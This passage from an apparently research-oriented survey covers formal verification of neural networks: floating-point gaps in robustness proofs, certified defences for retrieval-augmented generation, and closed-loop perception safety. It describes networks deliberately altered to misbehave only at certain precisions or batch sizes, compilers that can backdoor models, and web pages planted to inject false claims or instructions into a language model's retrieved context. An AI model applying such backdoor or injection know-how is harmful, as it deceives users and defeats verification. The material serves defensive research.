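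Zhu and colleagues show that repeating this simplification can make the zonotope grow without limit, even when a finite one contains all the correct weights. They solved the problem for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. With their choice of simplification, the procedure settles on a final zonotope, for which they derive a formula. This zonotope contains the best-fitting model for every possible dataset, so it does not depend on the number of updates or the starting point. The method handles uncertain features as well as uncertain labels, but only for linear models.

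### Which preparation steps the proofs cover

The certificates start from P, after the preparation script has finished. Possible-worlds methods also cover one earlier step, filling gaps in the data. If a cleaning tool chooses among the listed candidates for each gap, a prediction proved certain stays the same whichever candidates it chooses. The proof does not cover how the team arrived at the list.

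For the other methods, a guarantee about P applies to the raw data D only if one knows how much of P a change in D can affect. A script that resizes each picture on its own and divides the pixels by 255 preserves the guarantee, because one altered raw picture gives at most one altered prepared picture. That limit does not hold for steps that use the whole dataset at once, such as computing an average for normalization, removing near-duplicates and balancing the number of pictures per class.

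Levine and Feizi found this problem in code they had taken from earlier work. The code normalised the pictures with constants computed from the entire training set, even when it trained on only a small part of that set. A single planted picture could therefore have influenced every network in the vote, and the proof's central argument would have failed. They fixed this by computing the constants separately for each group. For the MNIST comparison, Sosnin and colleagues reduced each picture to 32 numbers with a method that uses all the pictures. This was sound only because the threat model allowed wrong labels but no changes to the pictures. The voting method for label errors depends on the same condition, because it learns shared features from all the pictures.

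Another limit is that these proofs are strongest when few records change, while a script's systematic errors tend to affect many at once. Several of the methods formally cover the script that drops every night-time picture, because it removes training data, but a certificate against 20 missing pictures does not help when thousands are missing.

The proofs also assume that the training settings do not depend on the data. In practice, teams choose the step size, the number of updates and sometimes the network design based on results on their data, so different data might have led to different choices. Removing one record also changes the random order in which many training programs read the rest. Abstract Gradient Training and the exact method assume this reordering does not happen, and Deep Partition Aggregation prevents it within each group by sorting the examples and fixing the seed. If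 the team retrains with a new seed, it needs new certificates, even if the data have not changed.

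## Proofs about the program that actually runs

Nearly all the proofs so far treat the network as a function computed in exact arithmetic, with no rounding. The deployed network (the network as it runs, with its number format, compiler, libraries and hardware) rounds almost every intermediate result, so it is a different mathematical function built from the same weights. The two functions usually agree closely, but a proof about one covers the other only when combined with a bound on their difference.

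### How the same weights give different answers

Most trained networks use float32, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can represent 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, but the next number it can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in float32, but 1 in float64,

where float64 keeps 53 binary digits. The order of the operations matters as well. A float32 program that subtracts first computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1.

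A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the software and hardware determine the order in which it adds them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured the effect on language models running on graphics processors. Changing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) generally changed the result for the same input. A major update of the numerical library changed the network's internal values by 1 to 5%.

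Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), mathematically never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a float32 counterexample in which an input of 15 produces 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 produces about 0.9374999.

Exporting or compiling a model can change more than the last digit of its output. Some exporters record the operations of a single run, so they can miss branches that the run did not take (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026, *TORCHLEAN*). The exchange format ONNX has several versions of its operators. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new edition of the standard specification language, a property file does not include the operator version, so the property's exact meaning depends on the accompanying model file.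 *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that unmodified deep-learning compilers can silently change a model's behaviour, and that an attacker can exploit this.

The largest deliberate change is quantization, which stores weights and intermediate values with far fewer digits to save memory and time. In an 8-bit fixed-point format with four binary digits after the point, every number is a multiple of 1/16 between −8 and 7.9375, so a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.3125. Rounding can change each weight by up to 1/32. A neuron with 100 inputs of size 1 can therefore be off by about 3.1 in the worst case, though the errors usually partly cancel.

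### Sound on paper, unsound in deployment

Careful verification tools account for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final interval is certain to contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this does not make a tool sound for the deployed network. If the deployment may add numbers in any order, then for any standard floating-point format there are inputs and an order of analysis for which the tool's interval excludes a result that the device can produce.

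The short sum above shows why. A tool that evaluates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right never has to round and reports the interval [1, 1]. A float32 device that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0. The interval contains the exact answer but not the device's. Running the tool in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would only describe the exact network more precisely.

If the device always uses one known order, interval bounds that follow the same order, precision and rounding cover its output. Otherwise the tool would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

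They also tested real tools. They altered a network for handwritten digits so that it worked normally in some computing environments and misclassified almost all of the same pictures in others. Its accuracy was 98.11% in the normal state and 0.11% in the other. One altered network switched between the two states when the batch size went from ten pictures to one, on the same graphics processor and with the same software.

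The test covered four kinds of planted behaviour and ten configurations of eight verifiers, each run on 100 pictures. All ten configurations missed two of the behaviours, one that depended on numerical precision and one that depended on the order of addition. All ten caught another order-dependent behaviour, and four configurations caught the remaining one.

Of the two behaviours that every verifier missed, the precision-dependent one is the more serious practical concern, because it appeared whenever the network ran at the wrong precision. The order-dependent one did not appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs but not a failure on a real device. Both require an attacker who can alter the network and knows something about where it will run.

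### Rounding in honest and hostile networks

An attacker who can choose only the inputs has much less control. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first systematic search for false robustness claims in this situation. It used ordinary robustly trained networks that classify digits and small photographs. Jia and Rinard searched close to the point where a complete verifier stopped declaring an image robust, and found pairs of images within the allowed distance that the running program classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. Different implementations of the same convolution layer made different numerical errors, so each needed its own search.

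A complete verifier certifies every robustness claim that is true in exact arithmetic, so it leaves no room for rounding error. The Lipschitz check, which compares the margin with the network's sensitivity, is conservative and might leave enough room. Toby Murray tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that was formally verified and computed in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

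False certificates occurred on all three ordinary float32 models, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. One grey level is about 0.004 on the same scale, roughly 2,000 times the largest of these radii. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, Murray used an attack to search for 8-bit images that would refute the certificates of real test images, and found none.

The result changed when Murray chose the weights adversarially. The altered digit network computed almost the same function in exact arithmetic, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but its rounding errors were about a million times larger. The certifier, which accounts only for exact arithmetic, certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The attack found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. For similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion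 MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, since the attack can miss counterexamples.

### A separate allowance for rounding

Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far the deployed network can deviate from it. The argument takes three steps from the original input x to any allowed input x′:

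- the computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′, minus a rounding allowance E(ball) that holds for every allowed input
- the exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x, minus Lε
- the exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x, minus a rounding allowance E(centre)

The certificate therefore requires

computed margin at x > Lε + E(centre) + E(ball),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, so the earlier factor √2 is no longer needed.

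The allowances come from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. If D(k) bounds the deviation after layer k, then

D(k) = a(k) · D(k−1) + b(k),  with D(0) = 0.

Here a(k) is the most the layer can magnify an error it receives, and b(k) is the new rounding error it adds. b(k) grows with the size of the values and the number of products in each sum. A float32 sum of 784 products, one for each pixel in the image of a digit, is off by at most about 0.005% of the sum of its terms' absolute values. As long as each operation follows the standard rounding rules, this limit holds for every order of addition, which deals with the difficulty Szász and colleagues raised. The program also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

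The drawback is that fewer inputs pass. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. The last column uses tighter allowances, which Murray obtained by also running each network in float64 and measuring the difference.

| Task | Radius | Exact arithmetic | With rounding allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
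| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS physics data | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network. The 62-class character model with the same architecture loses only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for the characters.

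The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. It rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the adversarially altered networks. ERAN, the main public alternative, lost far more verified accuracy to rounding. On four of the five image models, it kept between 1.3% and 70% of the verified accuracy it had in exact arithmetic, even in a configuration that undercounted the rounding. Murray classes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, although ERAN's methods were among those that failed Szász and colleagues' test.

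Some of the gap remains. Murray's theory is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python. The networks consisted of fully connected layers and ran on a single processor thread that followed the standard rounding rules. The matrix units of graphics processors depart from those rules by cutting off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, as Cankaya describes. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the allowances become so large that the method certifies nothing.

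### Whether the supplier can be trusted

For a team that trained its own float32 network in the usual way, rounding is probably negligible compared with the other uncertainties. With the Lipschitz check, Murray found false certificates only for changes that no camera could register, and the attack on real test images found none. Jia and Rinard refuted a complete verifier at the full distance it allowed, but they first adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier was close to rejecting it. Ordinary inputs should rarely be that close to rejection, though an attacker who chooses the inputs can deliberately create ones that are. These searches don't prove that rounding is negligible, and the results depend on the number format. In float16, Murray's search on the same kinds of networks found false certificates at radii up to about 0.009, which is more than two grey levels on a single pixel.

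The risk is serious for a team that downloads a network from an unknown supplier. Jia and Rinard had already described a buyer who runs a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. An exact-arithmetic certificate is not enough to make that decision, since it looks the same for the unaltered digit network and the altered one. High test accuracy is not enough either, because the altered digit networks built by Murray and by Szász and colleagues both scored normally in at least one setting.

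A buyer who requires a rounding bound doesn't have to judge the supplier's honesty. On Murray's float32 models, the bound has little downside in most tasks and makes the distinction that matters. It protects the buyer only if the device computes as the bound assumes, so the buyer also has to know how the device will run the network.

### Verifying the code itself

One way to learn how a network will run is to translate it into C, the language of much embedded software, and check the code with general software verifiers, which represent rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of tasks and a wrong one in 3%, and reached no conclusion in the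 rest.

The verifiers solved 42% of the tasks about individual layers but under 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC, the most productive tool, gave 492 definite answers, but 121 were false alarms. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous error. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while its 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong.

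Translating a network into C can change the verification result. Of the tasks using complete networks from the neural-network verification contest, 208 had known violations, but for two of them, none of the recorded violations occurred when the C program ran. The C code also performs operations in one fixed order, so a result about it does not cover a graphics processor that uses a different order.

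### One definition for running and proving

George and colleagues designed TorchLean to prevent the drift between formats. A developer writes the network once in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. TorchLean turns the network into a graph of operations with precisely defined meanings. It can then evaluate the same graph with exact numbers for a theorem, with a bit-level model of float32 for execution, or with intervals for a robustness proof. Tensor shapes are part of the network's definition, so layers with incompatible shapes cause an error before anything runs.

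Outside tools can still do the difficult searching and produce a certificate, which Lean checks against the graph. A small classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits labeled 349 of 360 test pictures correctly, and Lean confirmed robustness for 318 of the 360. On 30 problems in the style of the verification contest, the methods built into Lean proved at most six, while an outside optimizer found bounds that would settle 13. Those additional results do not count as proved until Lean has checked the certificates.

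Computing with an explicit, bit-level model of float32 arithmetic is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times longer. TorchLean can use a graphics processor for speed, but the proof doesn't cover the code that runs there. That code is assumed to agree with the formal definition, and the developer has to test this assumption.

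Specialised chips also require a proof that the compiler's instructions make the chip carry out the intended operation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) describes a prototype for two open-source accelerator designs. Few other chips can be verified this way, because the proof needs a formal description of the chip. Only one compiler project appears to have published such descriptions for machine-learning accelerators, and it covers three.

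### Fixed order and whole numbers

Another option is to make the device more predictable. Cankaya found that graphics processors gave bit-for-bit identical results, even across separate cards, when the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exception was a small group of routines in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduced the results of several processor models on an ordinary computer, including a complete pass through a language model.

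A car suits this approach better than a cloud service. It has one type of computer and one software release, and it can process frames in batches of constant size, so the interval method could follow the actual order of operations. However, each update of a numerical library would require new proofs.

Developers can also force results to be identical across batch sizes. Cankaya cites one implementation that lost about 20% of its speed and a newer one whose developers report minimal overhead. *TAO* (2025) checks that a provider ran the right model without this overhead, by accepting any result within a stated error limit for each operation.

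Fixed-point arithmetic adds whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum unless the total overflows. Verification is still no easier in principle. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that checking a quantized network against linear constraints is NP-complete, the same class as in exact arithmetic. They attribute the harder class suggested by an earlier result to properties that refer to individual bits.

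Quantizing a verified network can void its guarantee, and for some designs a developer can check for this in advance. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, studied networks whose output is the solution of an equation, which the program approaches step by step. They showed that if the change in the weights stays within a single safety margin, the solution still exists and the steps still converge. In tests on handwritten digits, the steps diverged with three- and four-bit weights and converged with five or more, as the check predicted. Training with quantization in mind restored the guarantee at four bits. For ordinary networks, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to analyse quantization error.

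*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) found that quantization errors on small embedded devices are rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occur. The paper proposes computing the leading digits of each number first and continuing only when a decision requires more. For example, a ReLU often needs only the sign of its input. In one example network, 92.3% of comparisons needed only the first block of digits, but the worst case, an exact tie, needed 1,151 blocks.

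The software version works but adds considerable overhead, and the supporting hardware is still in development. A proof about the program assumes that no bits flip on the chip, but radiation or a deliberate attack can flip them, so the hardware design would also compute the leading digits three times.

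## Proofs about systems in which the model is one part

A network's output usually feeds another computation. A program may check it against other networks' answers, a language model may turn it into text, or a controller may use it to steer. Proving something about the whole system requires a bound on the network's output and a way to propagate that bound through the later stages. This is harder in a closed loop, because each output affects the next input.

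### Networks combined by logical rules

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) certifies pipelines with a sensing part and a reasoning part. The sensing part consists of several networks, each of which gives the probability that a statement about the input is true, such as "this is a stop sign" or "this sign is octagonal". The reasoning part combines these probabilities with known rules, such as "every stop sign is octagonal", to compute a final probability. The certificate guarantees that the final probability stays on the correct side of one half.

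Randomized smoothing supplies the bounds on the networks. If a smoothed network gives a statement probability p for one picture, its probability p′ for any picture within distance ε satisfies

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

With p = 0.9 and ε = σ, p′ lies between about 0.61 and 0.99.

The reasoning part is typically a Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical rules. It scores every way of labeling the statements true or false. The score is the product of the neural networks' probabilities for those labels, lowered if the labels break a rule. The final probability of a statement is the total score of the labelings in which it is true, divided by the total score of all labelings.

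Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, illustrate this with a stop sign under attack. The main detector's probability may fall to 0.3, but a detector for the letters "STOP" stays at 0.9 or above. Take the single rule "if the letters are there, it is a stop sign", and suppose that breaking it divides a combination's score by ten. If the detectors give s for the sign and t for the letters, the final probability of a stop sign is

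s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − 0.9t)).

This rises with both s and t, so the worst case is s = 0.3 and t = 0.9, which gives 0.69. The rule makes the certificate possible, but if the attacker can also lower the letter detector's output to 0.3, the result is 0.37 and the certificate fails. A rule can also help the attacker. On a speed-limit sign with s = 0.2, raising t from 0.05 to 0.9 increases the final probability of "stop sign" from 0.21 to 0.57.

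With 25 statements there are over 33 million combinations. Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of a Markov logic network is #P-hard in general, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method therefore applies where the final probability is feasible to compute. They bound this probability, a ratio of two sums, by bounding each sum separately, which is sound but can be loose. They also derived exact bounds for Bayesian networks, which link statements by conditional probabilities, when the networks are shaped like binary trees.

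The test used pictures of 18 kinds of primate and 25 networks, one for each kind and one for each of seven broader groups such as "ape". One rule was that every gorilla is a great ape, and another was that nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The attacker could change the inputs of a randomly chosen share of the networks. The table gives the percentage of cases with a guaranteed correct answer, for smoothing noise of σ = 0.5.

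| Share of networks attacked | Radius 0.5, with rules | Radius 0.5, single network | Radius 1.0, with rules | Radius 1.0, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9 | 47.6 | 73.1 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 74.1 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 16.2 |
| 30% | 69.1 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 46.4 | 26.2 | 15.8 |

Part of the pipeline's advantage comes from the threat model. The pipeline benefits from every network that the attacker cannot reach, whereas the single network's result hardly depends on the share of networks attacked. In a car, all 25 networks might read the same camera frame, so a sticker on the sign would reach them all. The radius of 0.5 is also small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by about a third of a grey level.

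In the 2022 experiment with German road signs, the attacker changed the input picture itself. Twelve of the networks recognized types of sign, and thirteen recognized attributes such as an octagonal border. The rules raised the best certified accuracy from 90.8% to 96.0% at a radius of 0.12, but only from 61.7% to 62.5% at a radius of 1.0.

The added knowledge must be true wherever the system operates and must distinguish between the answers an attacker wants the system to confuse. Yang and colleagues point out that if an attack completely fools the gorilla network, their rules may not distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee or an orangutan, since all three are great apes. Likewise, a rule about octagons protects stop signs but cannot help tell a 20 speed-limit sign from a 50 one.

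They also tested networks that extract share prices from news articles, with rules such as "the price change must match the two prices". Because they had no good way to certify networks that read text, they assumed a limit on how far an attack could lower each network's confidence. With a limit of 0.5, the rules raised certified accuracy from 94.7% to 100%. The guarantee covers only the steps after the networks produce their outputs, so it doesn't establish how much of an article an attacker could rewrite without changing the result.

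### Answers based on documents that may be false

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds documents about a question and a language model answers from them. An attacker who gets a web page into the search results can plant a false claim or an instruction to the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the first defence with a guarantee against such attacks. The model answers from each passage separately, and the program combines the answers. The guarantee uses the same argument as voting among separately trained networks, with passages in place of groups of training data.

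Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can insert one. Wherever the new passage ranks, it pushes out only the lowest-ranked original, so nine originals remain. For a multiple-choice question, the certifier counts the answers from those nine passages. If the leading answer is ahead by more than one vote, the inserted passage cannot change the result.

Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from these keywords alone. With nine usable answers from clean passages and one from the attacker's, a keyword must occur in at least two answers. The certifier sorts the keywords accordingly:

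- a keyword in two or more clean answers always stays
- a keyword in one clean answer stays only if the attacker's passage repeats it
- a keyword in no clean answer never gets in

The certifier then runs the model on every set of keywords the attacker could produce and records the worst answer. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, the certifier stops and counts the question as uncertified.

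When one passage in ten was malicious, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. Both shares fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The tests used 100 questions from each dataset and two language models with about seven billion parameters.

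Actual attacks did less damage than the certificates allow for. On one dataset, the keyword version answered 72% of questions correctly under attack, although only 38% were certified. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between these figures. Reading each passage alone makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several passages.

Later methods are designed to keep more of the information in the documents, but their guarantees depend on further assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately. A second network checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it gives priority to documents that the search engine ranked higher.

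The theorem states that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, as long as at most a fifth of them are malicious and the checker rarely errs. For ten documents, two of them malicious, the checker would have to report false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs of clean answers. Its accuracy is about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores do not measure false contradictions directly, but they leave considerable doubt about whether the checker meets this condition. The theorem also applies only when the number of documents is large enough.

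*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity. It represents groups of documents as vectors, called embeddings, whose directions reflect the meaning of the text. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups and uses the group at its centre. The guarantee requires most groups to be clean. Eight documents in groups of three make 56 groups. One malicious document leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers just one.

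The guarantee also limits only how far the combined embedding can turn. In tests with Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the average certified limit was between 69 and 82 degrees, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity. Attacks succeeded in only 1% to 4% of those tests, much less often than this limit suggests, but the proof does not imply that low rate.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document shifts the internal state of a separate network, and discards the documents whose shifts differ most from the majority's. Quan and colleagues proved that only clean documents remain if fewer than half of the documents are malicious and their shifts are clearly separated from those of the clean ones. They note that some false documents may not be separated this way. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has no access to the separate network,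 whereas RobustRAG does not need this secrecy.

Even a perfect method of combining answers works only if the number of bad documents stays below some limit. Attackers can publish many pages, and websites copy from one another. If six of ten pages repeat the same false press release, one original error produces six wrong votes.

### Reachable states and invariants

Repeated errors are a greater problem in a closed loop, where each one changes the starting point for the next step. Suppose a vehicle should follow a centre line. Its true position is x metres to the right of the line, and the network estimates x + e, where e is the perception error. At each step, the controller corrects a fifth of the estimated offset:

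x(next) = x − 0.2(x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e.

Reachability analysis computes, one step at a time, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If x starts within 0.5 m of the line and e is never larger than 0.5 m in either direction, the next offset is at most

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 m.

The vehicle is therefore still within 0.5 m, and the same argument applies to every later step. A set that the system cannot leave once inside is called an invariant. Finding one proves safety for unlimited time without computing further steps.

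Now suppose the network occasionally misjudges the position by 3 m, in the direction that steers the vehicle away from the line. One such error can move it from 0.5 m to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 m. After n of them in a row, the offset is

x(n) = 3 − 2.5 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is already 1.7 m after three errors and about 2.7 m after ten. If the ten errors are instead ten steps apart, with errors of at most 0.5 m in between, the vehicle recovers most of the way each time and never goes beyond about 1.06 m. Over 100 steps the error rate is 10% in both cases. Whether the vehicle stays within, say, 1.5 m depends on how the errors cluster.

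### Why a pixel-level certificate gives no bound in metres

The invariant requires a bound on e for every picture the camera could take from a given position. A pixel-level certificate does not provide this bound, because it covers only small changes to one picture and can hold even when the model's answer is wrong. A shadow, a wet surface or a lower sun can change many pixels by far more than the certificate allows.

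A Lipschitz constant could in principle convert a bound on pixel changes into a bound on error in metres, but only near a reference picture whose error is known. A developer would need such a picture close to every picture that the camera might take. The underlying problem, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, is that specifying an image network's inputs directly would mean defining every picture that looks like a runway, whereas a range of positions and angles is easy to write down.

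### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues avoided that definition by training a generator, a network that produces pictures. Their system steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on the wing takes a picture, from which a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

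The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting its output to the perception network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Existing tools can then bound the steering angle for each small cell of positions and headings and compute which cells the aircraft could enter next. A starting cell is safe if no chain of cells from it leads off the runway.

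With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it near the centre within a few seconds, for every picture the generator can produce. To make the proof feasible, they reduced the original colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale pictures of 8 by 16, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They also replaced the generator they first trained with a smaller network, because the verification tool could not easily handle the original.

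The weakest premise is that the generator covers what the camera would see. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To check its coverage, they computed how far each training picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. This test can reveal gaps in the generator, but not conditions that are missing from the training pictures.

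Later work has made the proofs much stronger without closing this gap. In a benchmark for emergency braking, a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images, 20 times a second. The starting states, up to 60 m from the obstacle and up to 30 m/s, are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) decided every cell of the greyscale version, where Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% undecided.

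| Source of the pictures | Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure first simulates many random starts in each cell to look for failures. If it finds none, it computes the reachable states forwards in time, dividing the problem into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. Finally, it works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and shows that the vehicle cannot be in any of them. The backward step proved the safety of 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

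Most of the failures are probably due to the starting states rather than the network. In the benchmark, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so a car at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the starting states, the car is already closer than that, and no controller could prevent a collision.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a world model, here a network that draws the scene for a given state and physical conditions such as lighting. The proof covers a whole range of conditions and allows them to change at every step. This includes the worst possible sequence, so the proof needs no assumption about how errors cluster. Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed.

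The complete proof for the greyscale version covers pictures from the generator, which are less realistic than those from a greyscale world model. The generator scored 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out pictures, where 1 means identical, and the world model scored 0.713. Akinwande and colleagues report that the generator reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure. An inaccurate generator can leave out real pictures that would cause a crash, and it can cause false alarms by producing pictures that no camera would take. The held-out pictures themselves came from a simulator, and there is no formal guarantee that either model matches a real camera.

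A less accurate network can also be easier to verify. On the colour version, the procedure verified only ten cells in about ten hours of computing with a perception network of the benchmark's original design, which had an average distance error of 0.17 m. It verified 120 cells with a simpler network, which had an average error of 0.38 m.

### Error probabilities in place of the camera

A developer can also model only the network's mistakes, without modelling the pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They ran the perception network on labelled pictures and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. The resulting table of probabilities replaces both the camera and the network in the analysis.

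The table, the controller and the equations of motion together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A standard tool can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. The table's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues added confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test pictures. They also extracted rules from the network to act as guards while the system runs.

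The method assumes that the network's errors at different steps are independent, given the true state. Suppose 10% of frames in the centre-line example have the 3 m error. If these errors are independent, the chance that three given frames in a row all have it is 1 in 1,000. If they occur because a low sun dazzles the camera 10% of the time, the chance is close to 1 in 10. Three such errors in a row are enough to move the vehicle from 0.5 m to 1.7 m, so the calculation could understate the danger about a hundredfold.

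*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) improves on this by making a separate table for each environmental condition, because a single table had given overly imprecise results. In the example, the low sun would have its own table, with a much higher error rate. Separate tables remove the clustering that comes from the listed conditions, but not clustering from unlisted causes, such as a worn stretch of runway marking that the camera sees for several seconds.

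### Contracts on the perception error

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a map from each true state to a set of acceptable estimates, defined together with an invariant of the closed loop. The proof must show that the network's estimates always lie in the acceptable set and that any estimate in that set keeps the system within the invariant.

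In the centre-line example, the vehicle stays within 0.5 m as long as

4x − 2.5 ≤ e ≤ 4x + 2.5.

On the line itself, the contract allows the estimate to be wrong by up to 2.5 m in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where x = 0.5, the estimate may be up to 4.5 m too far to the right but no more than 0.5 m too far to the left. The limit is looser on the right because an error in that direction only makes the controller steer back more strongly. A uniform limit of 0.5 m would reject many networks that are safe in this loop.

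Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies them to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The paper's algorithm uses test data and the safety requirement to refine the contract, and identifies the states and conditions in which the system is safe. It can also find conditions that may break the contract, such as a low sun.

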